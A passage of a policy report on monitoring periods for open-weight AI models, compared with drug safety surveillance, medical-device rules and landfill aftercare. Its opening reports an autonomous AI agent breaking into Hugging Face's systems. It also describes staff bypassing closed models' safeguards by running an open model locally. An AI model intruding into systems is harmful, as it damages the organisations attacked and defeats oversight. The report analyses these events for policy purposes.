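Open models can also reduce harm. The AI Wire reports that an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. When staff tried to analyse the captured attack code, the safeguards of the leading closed models blocked the work, so staff ran a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on their own servers instead. A full account of an open model's risk would subtract benefits like this one from the harms.

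People disagree about how dangerous today's open models are in practice. After Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing product, but the warning may still be right. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which reports the warning, argues that early tests of other open models suggest the threat may be smaller than feared.

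### Who could monitor if the developer stops

Hosting sites are the most obvious candidates to monitor open-weight models. Hugging Face can see who uploads a model, which versions name it as their source and how often people request its files, and it can remove a version that breaks its rules. Casper and colleagues note that such sites struggle to identify these versions reliably among so many models. People can also upload a removed version to another site, such as China's ModelScope.

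Companies that run open models for paying customers can see much more, because they handle the requests and answers as the developer of a hosted model does. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro at home, so most of its users will probably depend on a company that could log misuse and close accounts. Smaller models such as gpt-oss-120b are easier to run privately and therefore harder to monitor this way.

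Developers can use licences to enlist these companies. According to Xataka, Z.ai replaced its permissive licence for GLM-5.3 with one that requires a security review from providers with more than $10 billion in revenue. CafeF reports that very large operators need a separate agreement with Moonshot to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. With such terms, a developer knows who its largest hosts are and could require them to report incidents even after it stops its own monitoring, but the terms have no effect on anyone who ignores the licence.

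Governments already test open-weight models without needing the developer's permission. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release, and has since tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. AISI plans to keep evaluating leading open-weight models. Focusing on leading models would catch new dangers early but would leave out older models such as gpt-oss-120b unless someone returned to them.

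Academic researchers can study old models at any time, including how people modify and share them, but their work depends on funding and on someone keeping the data current. The weekly download records in *Economies of Open Intelligence* end in August 2025, the month OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b.

A developer has the most control over a model before publishing its weights. Z.ai first had vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and released the weights last. While the model ran only on servers it controlled, Z.ai could have changed the safeguards or cancelled the release. Two weeks is long enough to notice an abrupt fault like GPT-4o's flattery, but not to detect harm that builds up over months. Z.ai has been more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.4. Xataka reports that the company will publish the weights once it finishes strengthening the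 model's security, but has not given a date.

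## Medicines: how long to watch for side effects

A company can recall unsold packets of a medicine but not doses people have already taken, and some side effects appear years after the last dose. Regulators rarely set an end date for monitoring a medicine. They let monitoring become lighter as the medicine ages, and for a few treatments they require companies to follow each patient for a fixed number of years.

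The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines in the United States. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses many new medicines and coordinates safety monitoring with national agencies. Medical devices have separate rules.

### What a trial can rule out

Approval depends mainly on pivotal trials, the studies meant to show that a medicine works. Most pivotal trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to research by Joseph Ross of Yale University and colleagues, reported in The Hospitalist.

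Suppose none of the n patients in a trial has a particular side effect. The true risk could still be above zero. If each patient's risk is p, the chance that all n escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the solution is close to p = 3/n, which is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read about an operation with no complications, and limited its use to groups of more than 30 patients.

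| Patients in the trial, none with the side effect | Highest plausible risk | Possible cases among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 164 | 1.8% | 18,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

The row for 164 patients comes from real approvals. The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a medicine for a serious disease based on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* covers such approvals from 2009 to 2018 and reports that the pivotal trials had a median of 164 patients and a median length of ten months.

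The rule gives an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower. It also works only if doctors would recognise a case when they saw one. If a medicine causes heart attacks in people who are prone to them, some patients in the trial would have had heart attacks without it, so only a comparison with untreated patients can show that it caused more.

### Why a short follow-up finds nothing

The rule of three covers only the period for which the trial follows its patients. If a harm has a delay, the number of cases that researchers can expect to see is

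N × p × F(T)

where N is the number of people exposed, p is each person's eventual risk, and F(T) is the share of cases that have appeared by time T after exposure.

Suppose a medicine eventually harms 1 person in 100, with cases spread evenly between eight and twelve years after treatment. Of 3,000 patients, about 30 would be harmed. A trial that followed them for one year or five years would find no cases, because none appear before year eight. A ten-year trial would find about 15. Enrolling a million patients would not help a five-year trial. About 10,000 of them would eventually be harmed, but the trial would still find no cases.

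A monitoring period that starts at launch follows many patients for less than its full length, because people start taking the medicine on different dates. Suppose 10,000 people start each year for five years, and 1 in 1,000 suffers a harm exactly four years after the first dose. That makes about 50 cases in total, but only about ten will have appeared when a five-year monitoring period ends, because only people who started in the first year will have reached the four-year mark.

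### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen. From the 1940s, doctors gave it to pregnant women because they believed it prevented miscarriage. A trial at the University of Chicago found in 1953 that it did not, but many doctors went on prescribing it.

The harm from the drug DES appeared in the daughters of women who took it while pregnant. *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer, 1971) described eight women aged 15 to 22 with a vaginal cancer that doctors rarely saw at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES early in pregnancy, but none of the 32 mothers in the comparison group had. In November 1971 the FDA told doctors not to give the drug to pregnant women.

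Later estimates put the cancer risk at about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters. By the rule of three, researchers would have needed to follow about 3,000 daughters for about two decades to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. A 15-year study would have ended before any of the eight diagnoses. Following only the women who took the drug would never have revealed this cancer.

Herbst and colleagues needed only eight patients because the cancer was so unusual. More common harms took much longer to establish. *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (Hoover and colleagues, 2011) combined long-term studies of 4,653 exposed daughters and 1,927 unexposed women. By the age of 45, 33.3% of the exposed group had experienced infertility, compared with 15.5% of the unexposed group. A doctor could not have confidently attributed a single patient's infertility to DES. Researchers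 found the difference because they had followed both groups for decades.

It was also still necessary to look for harm after DES use in pregnancy ended. A girl born in 1971 to a mother who had taken DES turned 19, a typical age for the cancer, in about 1990.

### How monitoring becomes lighter

For most medicines, monitoring starts with spontaneous reports, in which a patient, doctor or company describes a suspected side effect. US law requires companies to pass on certain reports. Reporting is voluntary for patients and, except for certain events after vaccination, for doctors. The FDA received about 780,000 reports in 2011 and more than 2.3 million in 2021. According to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, the agency moved its database to a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, on 11 March 2026. The agency now publishes reports as they arrive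 instead of every quarter (PharmTech, 2026).

Spontaneous reports can reveal very rare harms because they cover everyone who takes a medicine. But many people never report, and news coverage of a problem can prompt a rush of reports, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how often a harm occurs. Under-reporting also weakens the rule of three. If people report only one case in ten, receiving no reports from 10,000 users is equivalent to seeing no cases among 1,000 carefully observed patients, and the risk could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

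Companies must also send regulators periodic safety reports, which summarise new cases and reassess the medicine. In the United States these are due every quarter for the first three years after approval and yearly after that. The standard EU schedule is every six months for the first two years on the market, yearly for the next two and every three years after that, although regulators can set a different interval for a particular substance. Over ten years, a company on the standard schedules would file 19 periodic reports in the United States and eight in the EU.

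*Best Practices for FDA Staff* (FDA, 2024) instructs reviewers to screen all newly received reports on a new medicine every week for its first three years. After that, they screen weekly only for events of particular interest and run a statistical search of all reports at least once a year. Surveillance continues "for the life of the product".

If the FDA approves an existing medicine for a new disease, group of patients or form of delivery that raises its safety concerns, the three years of closer screening start again, because people will use the medicine differently. OpenAI has similarly promised to reassess a model after a significant change in deployment, although the company decides for itself when that has happened.

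Generic medicines, the copies that other companies may sell once a patent expires, resemble open-weight models in that the original developer does not control them. Generic makers must also report side effects. The FDA keeps monitoring generics and expects some rare harms to become visible only after generics have increased the number of users. But patients often name the original brand when they report a problem with a generic, so reviewers can struggle to tell whose product was involved.

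EU regulators have also kept a list of medicines under additional monitoring since 2013. It includes medicines with a new active substance and those whose makers must still complete certain safety studies. Their leaflets carry an inverted black triangle and a request for patients and doctors to report suspected side effects. A medicine normally stays on the list for five years, or until its maker has met the conditions that put it there. The triangle is then removed, but ordinary monitoring continues.

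### Scheduled reviews that regulators dropped

From 2007, US law required the FDA to analyse the side-effect reports on each new drug 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. Many medicines for rare diseases never reached 10,000 users, so their reviews never came due.

The reviews that did take place found little. Sekine, Pinnow and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the impact of scheduled postmarketing safety summary analyses*, looked at 458 newly approved products, 300 of which had a scheduled review. For 11 of them, the review found a new problem that led to a label change. Fewer than 2% of the study's 713 safety-related label changes came from the reviews.

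Congress dropped the requirement in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act, and told the FDA to publish its best practices for surveillance instead. The FDA's *Drug and Biologics Safety Surveillance Best Practice Statement* called the reviews largely redundant and said they left too little room to adjust the work to each product's risk. The FDA was judging its own workload, but the figures support its conclusion. However, the agency was already screening incoming reports between reviews, so the figures are little help in estimating how much a scheduled review would find without that monitoring.

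The EU is removing its own fixed checkpoint, the five-year renewal of marketing authorisations. At present, a company must apply to renew its authorisation after five years, and regulators weigh the medicine's benefits and risks again. The renewed authorisation normally has no end date, though regulators can require a second renewal on safety grounds. Debrecen Sun's *EMA welcomes political agreement on new EU pharmaceutical legislation* (2025), a reprint of an EMA statement, explains that authorisations will instead be unlimited by default, with a renewal only where EMA's scientific committees want one for safety reasons.

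The European Parliament adopted the reform on 25 November 2026. According to Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026), most of the new rules will apply 24 months after the legislation enters into force, which points to the end of 2028 or early 2029. The five-year renewal required companies to justify a medicine again on a known date, and they had to keep reporting side effects afterwards. Under the new rules, a company will have to justify its medicine again only if a committee sees a reason to ask.

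### How long problems take to surface

The best evidence on timing comes from *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026). For all 560 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019, the study counted three kinds of safety action through the end of 2024: withdrawal for safety reasons, an added boxed warning (the most prominent warning on a US label) and a public safety communication.

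The FDA took such action on 130 of the medicines. For 39 of them, or 30%, the first action came more than five years after approval, so a five-year monitoring period would have ended before it. The true share is probably higher, because the most recent approvals had only just passed five years when the study ended.

Doernberg and colleagues also tested whether the 2007 law, which let the FDA require safety studies after approval, had led to earlier safety actions. Among medicines with an action in the first five years, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. Across all the medicines, they found no statistically significant difference in timing.

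Counting only the first action on each medicine leaves out later discoveries about it. Stefanovski, Manevski and colleagues (2025), in *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents*, read every version of the US labels of 37 cancer drugs that had been on the market for at least ten years. The average label listed 5.1 serious warnings at approval and 8.5 ten years later. Thirty of the 37 drugs (81%) gained a new warning five or more years after approval, and nine (24%) gained one after more than ten years.

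New warnings became less frequent with time, which supports the practice of reducing monitoring without stopping it. They continued partly because doctors kept finding new uses for the drugs. Companies add more cancers to the list a drug is approved to treat, patients take the drug for longer or alongside other treatments, and side effects appear that the original trials could not have shown. Four of the drugs, however, ended up with fewer boxed warnings than before.

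Estimates vary with the medicines studied. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved on early evidence and counts any new serious warning as a safety action. Of these drugs, 69% had at least one action, a median of 2.2 years after approval. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* covers only medicines that companies or regulators removed from sale. The median time from launch to first withdrawal was 18 years, or 10 for medicines launched after 1960.

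The same review found a trend towards faster withdrawal of newer medicines. Some of that trend is probably real, but some is an artefact of when the list was compiled. A drug launched in 2005 could appear on a list compiled in 2015 only if it was withdrawn within ten years, while a drug launched in 1965 could appear even if it was withdrawn after 40 years.

### Required studies that never finish

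Spontaneous reports are poor at detecting slow or common harms, so regulators often require companies to run further studies after approval. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) tracked 614 studies that the FDA had required, or companies had agreed to, in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed just over half and had not started about a fifth. Most of the rest were still running or behind schedule.

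A study may be unfinished because the company is delaying it, or because patients are hard to recruit once they can get the medicine without joining a trial. Either way, doctors keep prescribing the medicine while the question stays open. Any duty that consists of a promise to investigate later has this weakness, because the company already has its approval and the regulator's strongest threat, withdrawing the medicine, would also hurt patients who benefit from it.

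### Fifteen years of follow-up after gene therapy

For some gene therapies, regulators measure the monitoring period from each patient's treatment and base its length on how the treatment could cause harm. The FDA's January 2020 guidance recommends following patients for 15 years if the treatment inserts genetic material into their chromosomes, because an insertion in the wrong place can make a cell grow out of control. For treatments based on adeno-associated virus, which mostly does not insert genetic material into chromosomes, it recommends up to five years.

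The concern about insertions comes from a French trial that began in 1999, in which doctors used a modified virus to treat boys born without a working immune system. The treatment worked in nine of them, but four of the nine developed leukaemia between 31 and 68 months after treatment. A two-year follow-up would have ended before the first case.

CAR-T therapy, which the FDA first approved in 2017, raises a similar worry. Doctors collect a patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, add a gene that makes the cells attack a cancer, and return them in a single infusion. The FDA approved the products on condition that manufacturers follow patients for 15 years to look for second cancers. It also placed them in a restricted programme because the infusion can cause a dangerous immune response and damage to the nervous system, usually soon afterwards. The programme required hospitals to have special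 certification and immediate access to tocilizumab, which treats the immune reaction.

| Date | What regulators did about CAR-T |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The FDA announced that it had received reports of T-cell cancers in treated patients |
| January 2024 | The FDA began changing the labels of all six approved products |
| April 2024 | The FDA required a boxed warning and called for lifelong monitoring of patients |
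| June 2024 | EMA's safety committee finished its own review and also recommended lifelong monitoring |
| June 2025 | The FDA ended the restricted programme but kept the 15-year studies |
| February 2026 | FDA officials recommended long-term follow-up for CAR-T treatments of autoimmune disease |

AABB's *CBER Leaders Address Secondary Cancers After CAR T-Cell Therapy in NEJM Editorial* (2024) summarises a January 2024 *New England Journal of Medicine* article in which two FDA officials, Peter Marks and Nicole Verdun, reported that the agency knew of 22 T-cell cancers after more than 27,000 US doses of CAR T-cell therapy. EMA's committee later counted 38 cases among about 42,500 patients. Both figures come to roughly 1 in 1,000, and both could be too low, because relying on reports after approval may lead to underestimates, according to a warning quoted in The Hospitalist.

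In *FDA Requires Boxed Warning for T cell Malignancies*, FDA (2024) concluded that these cancers may appear within weeks of the infusion. The problem still took about six years from the first approval to become public, mainly because the cancers are so rare. If 1 patient in 1,000 develops one, a trial of 100 patients would miss the problem about nine times out of ten. Spontaneous reports and continuing trials from the whole class of products revealed it well before any 15-year study had ended.

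Investigators could also test tumours for evidence that the treatment had caused them. The FDA asks doctors who find a new cancer to contact the manufacturer for instructions on collecting samples and testing them for the added gene. EMA's committee had test results for half of its 38 cases, and seven of those tumours contained the gene. Finding the gene is far stronger evidence that the treatment caused the cancer than timing alone, though it is not proof. Investigators who suspect that a particular AI model contributed to a cyberattack usually have no comparable test.

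By 2025, hospitals had years of experience with the early reactions, and reports of them had remained stable. In *FDA Eliminates Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, FDA (2025) explains that the restricted programme was no longer necessary and that ending it should help patients in rural areas. The agency also shortened the time patients must stay near a hospital to two weeks. It left the 15-year cancer studies unchanged, because a stable rate of early reactions is not evidence about cancers that may take a decade to develop.

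As CAR-T patients live longer, late harms matter more. Legend Biotech (2026), which makes a CAR-T product, reported that 10 of 20 patients in a small trial were alive without their cancer progressing five years after one infusion. Between the analyses at about 30 and 61 months, one of the 20 developed a new leukaemia, which the company recorded only because it was still following the patients. One case is not enough to show that CAR-T was responsible, especially in patients who have had other cancer drugs.

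People with autoimmune diseases may live with the effects of CAR-T therapy even longer. Fierce Biotech's *FDA signals tailored approach to ‘carefully shepherd’ CAR-T therapy for autoimmune diseases* reports that FDA officials recommended long-term follow-up in 2026, partly to track effects on fertility. They did not say how many years it should last.

Both regulators also recommend lifelong monitoring, but manufacturers are required to monitor patients for only 15 years. A child who received CAR-T at the age of eight in 2018 will leave the manufacturer's study in 2033, aged 23. Any later monitoring will depend on the patient's own doctors, who must know about the infusion and think to report a cancer. Company records may not help them, since companies must keep side-effect records on prescription drugs for ten years, according to PolicyRisk's summary of a US government notice.

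## Medical devices, including those that use AI

An implant can stay in a patient's body for decades, and unlike a medicine it can break, run on software and depend on its maker for repairs. In the United States, the FDA can order a manufacturer to answer a particular question about a device within a limited time, while EU law requires manufacturers to monitor every device throughout its lifetime. Devices that use AI are difficult for both approaches because their accuracy can fall even if nobody changes the software.

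### Section 522 orders in the United States

Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order studies of devices in classes II and III, the middle and highest of three risk classes. According to the FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Program*, the agency can order a study if the device's failure would probably have serious health consequences, if many children are likely to use it, if it is meant to stay in the body for more than a year, or if it keeps people alive outside hospitals and similar facilities.

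Each FDA surveillance order sets a "surveillance question", such as how often a new heart valve cracks. The FDA can issue the order during approval or after the device is on sale. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarket Surveillance* (2002), the manufacturer must submit a study plan within 30 days of the order and start the study within 15 months of it. If the manufacturer does not comply, the FDA can have the devices seized and seek fines or prosecution.

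The U.S. law *21 USC 360l* lets the FDA order up to 36 months of prospective surveillance, a study that identifies its patients at the start and follows them from then on. A longer period requires the manufacturer's agreement or, failing that, a dispute resolution process. For devices that many children will use, the FDA can order a longer study on its own authority if it needs the time to assess how the device affects growth and development, or how growth affects the device. The 36 months run from the start of surveillance, so an order issued in January 2027 could lead to a study that begins in April 2028 and ends in April 2031.

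Three years is short for an implant that should last fifteen. A three-year study of new patients will miss a joint replacement failure that begins in the eighth year. But the three-year limit applies only to prospective surveillance, so researchers could instead examine people who received the implant ten years ago and learn about a decade of wear in much less time.

The rules are stronger on what happens when a company's circumstances change. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer that stops selling a device must continue the study unless the FDA agrees to end it. If someone buys the company, the duty generally passes to the new owner. By contrast, the EU's Code of Practice for AI models defines monitoring as ending when a model leaves the market.

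The rules are weak on bankruptcy. A company that decides to close must tell the FDA within 30 days, discuss its plans to "complete or terminate" the study, and identify who will keep the records, but it does not have to set money aside to finish the work. Records must normally be kept for only two years after the FDA accepts the final report, so a study's data could be gone by the time a late harm gives someone a reason to re-examine them.

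The FDA also publishes the status of each study in a database that it updates every Sunday. This makes delays visible, which is useful because companies often leave required studies of medicines unfinished for years.

### Lifetime monitoring in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires manufacturers to actively gather and analyse data on the quality, performance and safety of each device "throughout its entire lifetime", in proportion to its risk. This duty applies even if no regulator has raised a question about the device.

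| | Section 522 orders (US) | Device regulation (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Which devices | Class II and III devices that meet one of four criteria, if the FDA issues an order | All devices, with lighter duties for low-risk ones |
| What the manufacturer does | Carries out a study to answer a set question | Collects data continuously and reports on them |
| How long | Usually up to 36 months | The device's lifetime |
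| If sales stop | The study continues unless the FDA agrees to end it | The duty is tied to the device's lifetime, not to sales |

Under the 2017 text, manufacturers must update a safety report at least once a year for devices in the two highest classes, IIb and III, and at least every two years for class IIa devices. The report must include sales figures and an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. Spontaneous reports about medicines lack this information, and without it nobody can tell whether 50 failures are many or few. For implants and class III devices, a notified body (an independent organisation that certifies devices) reviews each report.

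Manufacturers must also report any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This catches a gradual decline in performance better than a rule that covers only deaths and serious injuries. But each manufacturer chooses its own statistical method and observation period, and a decline shows up only if doctors recognise the errors and report them.

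The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would loosen these rules. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, manufacturers of class IIb and III devices would update their safety reports once in the first year after certification and every two years after that, which would mean five reports over ten years instead of ten. The deadline for reporting some serious incidents would double to 30 days, but not for deaths, serious deterioration in health or public health threats. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), continuing reviews based on risk would replace the fixed five-year certificate, much as the EU is dropping the five-year renewal for medicines. Some software and powered implants would also move to a lower risk class.

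MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, defends lighter reporting with figures from the Commission's evaluation of the current law. Reports of serious incidents rose by 20%, but corrective actions rose by only 1%. The association concludes that more reporting does not automatically make products safer. That is true, but one software fix can resolve hundreds of reported incidents, so corrective actions need not rise as fast as reports. The figures also don't measure how many faults regulators would have missed with fewer reports.

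The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records that governments broadly supported the changes to surveillance, though several were wary of their combined effect. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the Council.

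Two of the committee's requests affect AI. It wants to remove requirements that duplicate the AI Act's and to allow certain device updates without a complete new assessment. The second change would help manufacturers correct a failing AI device quickly, but it would also make monitoring more important for catching bad updates.

### How an unchanged AI device becomes less accurate

An AI device learns patterns from past cases, and its accuracy depends on how closely new cases resemble them. The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies*, guidance for British health services, describes two ways new cases can come to differ. In data drift, the inputs change, for instance because the local population gets older. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the correct output. For example, software that diagnoses Covid-19 from symptoms will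 make more mistakes when a new variant causes different symptoms.

The effect of data drift is easy to calculate if the device's accuracy on each type of case stays the same. Overall accuracy is then

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

where w is each type's share of the cases and a is the device's accuracy on that type. Suppose a device reads 95% of images from an older scanner correctly but only 80% of those from a newer one. If the newer scanner produces 10% of a hospital's images, overall accuracy is 93.5%. If the hospital buys more of them and their share reaches 60%, accuracy falls to 86%, although the software is identical.

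A change in medical practice can do as much damage. A device might detect 90% of cases of a disease and correctly clear 95% of healthy people. Among 10,000 patients referred by specialists, 1,000 of whom have the disease, it would raise 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so two alarms in three would be right. If the hospital starts screening the general public, only 100 people in 10,000 may have the disease. The device would then raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in six or seven would be right, and doctors who had learned to trust its alarms would be wrong to keep doing so.

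To notice a decline, a hospital has to compare the device's answers with the correct ones. If a specialist rechecks 20 images a month in the scanner example, the decline raises the expected number of errors from 1.3 to 2.8, a change that is hard to tell from chance. With 200 images, the number rises from 13 to 28, a clear change. But rechecking takes up the specialist time that the device was meant to save. Hugh Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that a decline can go unnoticed for months.

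Drift weakens the case for relaxing the monitoring of AI devices as they age, as regulators do for medicines. Years of experience with a pill are evidence about the same chemical the next patient will take. If a hospital replaces its scanners after five good years with an AI device, those years are weaker evidence of how well the device will work in the sixth. A 36-month study under section 522 could also end before such a change happens.

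### What incident reports and recalls reveal

Measuring a decline in performance requires a reliable baseline, and few AI devices have one. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and publications for studies of every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. A device without such a study may still work well, but a hospital that sees worse results has little to compare them with.

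Incident reports are a poor substitute for monitoring. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The device was on the market for about three years before its maker added AI in 2021, and in that time the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports.

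The increase is large even allowing for the longer period, but the reports do not include the number of operations and are not designed to establish causes. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, told Reuters that no credible evidence connects the AI to the injuries. The case involves a change to the software, so it cannot show how an unchanged device behaves. The missing number of operations illustrates why a regulator would want usage figures alongside incident reports, as the EU requires.

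Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, Reuters reports. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar FDA rules. These early recalls probably have more to do with weak testing before release than with drift. A one-year monitoring period would have missed the other 57%.

Hospitals often do not know how well their tools work. In August, ECRI (2026), a US non-profit that tests medical equipment, published a survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. About 11 people (9%) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The sample is too small to give a national rate, and the survey covered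 tools such as software that writes up consultations as well as diagnostic systems.

### What regulators built in 2026

Harvey writes that in 2026 the UK, the EU and the United States each moved more of their oversight of medical AI from the approval stage to the period when devices are in use, but cautions that this will help only if someone funds and enforces the monitoring. The clearest example comes from the United States, where ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to build a surveillance system for AI devices. The FDA has now authorised more than 1,600 of these devices.

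ECRI will recruit hospitals across the country until March 2027. It will analyse 12 months of data on how AI devices perform there, publish the results in an online tool with performance dashboards, and test selected devices in its own laboratory. The laboratory tests can help show whether poor performance comes from the device or from the hospital, which may be unclear from hospital data alone. If a device does badly in one hospital but well in the laboratory, the cause may be that hospital's patients, scanners or way of working.

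This arrangement differs from a section 522 order because the manufacturer does not collect the evidence. The manufacturer therefore has less opportunity to choose a flattering measure, and hospitals could keep supplying data about a device after its maker closed. But the system will depend on which hospitals join and which devices they own. Twelve months is long enough to compare hospitals but too short to follow a slow decline, so ECRI or a successor would have to repeat the analysis to find one.

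ECRI has also opened its problem reporting network, which dates from 1972, to errors and near misses involving AI. This could catch problems that fall outside the new system, since the FDA regulates only a subset of AI health applications as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

The FDA is still working out what to require of devices built on generative AI. According to ExecutiveGov, a discussion paper the FDA published in August 2026 describes monitoring devices in proportion to their risk. It also suggests assessing their competence before release, using an approach loosely modelled on the training of doctors. A discussion paper imposes no duties on manufacturers.

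In Britain, the law makes the developer responsible for monitoring a device after release, and the NHS guidance requires the hospitals and clinics that use it to help. In England and Wales, a safety standard also requires them to monitor the effects of updates. Anyone can report a fault to the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card system. The guidance warns that software is more likely to lose accuracy once its developer stops supporting it, and that it then needs careful monitoring. In practice, the hospital has to do this monitoring. The guidance also cautions that the law has not settled who is liable for harm, so a hospital should not assume that the developer will bear all the liability.

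In November, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, similarly urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

### The Argus II retinal implant

Taking a device offline is not a solution for patients who depend on it. More than 350 people worldwide received the Argus II, an implant made by Second Sight Medical that let some blind people see patches of light and dark. According to Fierce Biotech, which summarised an investigation by the magazine IEEE Spectrum, the company began phasing out the implant in 2019 and then nearly failed because of financial trouble. By early 2022 patients could no longer get upgrades or repairs.

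Barbara Campbell had used her vision implant for four years when it shut down as she was changing trains in the New York subway. Science Friday quotes her as remembering a "beep, beep, beep" before her artificial vision vanished. Another patient, Jeroen Perk, lost the use of his implant when its processing unit broke in November 2020. Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes* reports that a third, Ross Doerr, complained that the manufacturer, Second Sight, had not contacted any of its patients after its financial difficulties that year.

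Patients had no obvious new source of support. Second Sight planned to merge with Nano Precision Medical, which made drug-delivery implants and had no eye implants of its own. Someone who loses access to a hosted AI model can usually switch to a newer one, but an Argus II patient would have needed surgery to replace the device with a competitor's, even if a suitable one existed.

In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg asks what responsibility a company has for keeping devices working once they become part of people. Monitoring rules cover only a small part of that responsibility. If the FDA had ordered a section 522 study of the Argus II, Second Sight would have had to keep collecting data after it stopped selling the implant, and a buyer would generally have inherited the task. The study would have recorded each failure, but the order would not have required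 either company to repair an implant.

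## Buried waste and stored carbon dioxide: long monitoring periods and transfer to the state

A company that closes a hazardous-waste landfill in the United States, unlike a manufacturer under an FDA surveillance order, must maintain the site as well as monitor it, usually for decades. Few companies can be relied on to last that long, so laws on buried waste and stored carbon dioxide also cover who pays if the operator fails and, in some cases, when a public body takes over the site.

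| | End rule | What the operator must show | Who has the site afterwards | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hazardous-waste landfills | 30 years after closure, which the regulator can shorten or extend | The site will stay safe without further care | The owner, with a permanent notice on the deed | The operator, which must guarantee the money in advance |
| US carbon dioxide storage | 50 years after injection stops, or another approved period, and then approval to close | The stored gas does not endanger drinking water | The operator, unless state law provides for a transfer | The operator until closure |
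| EU carbon dioxide storage | Transfer to the state, normally at least 20 years after closure | The gas will stay completely and permanently contained | The state | The operator, including at least 30 years of expected monitoring costs after the transfer |
| US uranium mill tailings | The operator's licence ends once the site meets the standards; public care has no end | The site meets the standards for covers and groundwater | The federal government, or the state if it chooses | The operator through a single payment, and taxpayers for any shortfall |

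### Thirty years after closure

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates hazardous waste under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, and many states run the programme themselves. An operator that closes a landfill owes no further care if it digs up all the waste and cleans up any contamination. If it leaves the waste in the ground, it enters a period of post-closure care, during which it must test the groundwater, maintain the cover that keeps rain out, and pump out leachate, the contaminated liquid that drains from buried waste.

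Deleting every copy of a hosted AI model would be like removing the waste. An open-weight model in circulation is more like waste left in place, except that nobody knows where all the copies are.

Post-closure care normally lasts 30 years. The regulator can shorten the period if less time is enough to protect people and the environment, for example because test results show that the site is secure. It can extend the period if more time is necessary, for example because the results suggest that harmful amounts of waste could escape.

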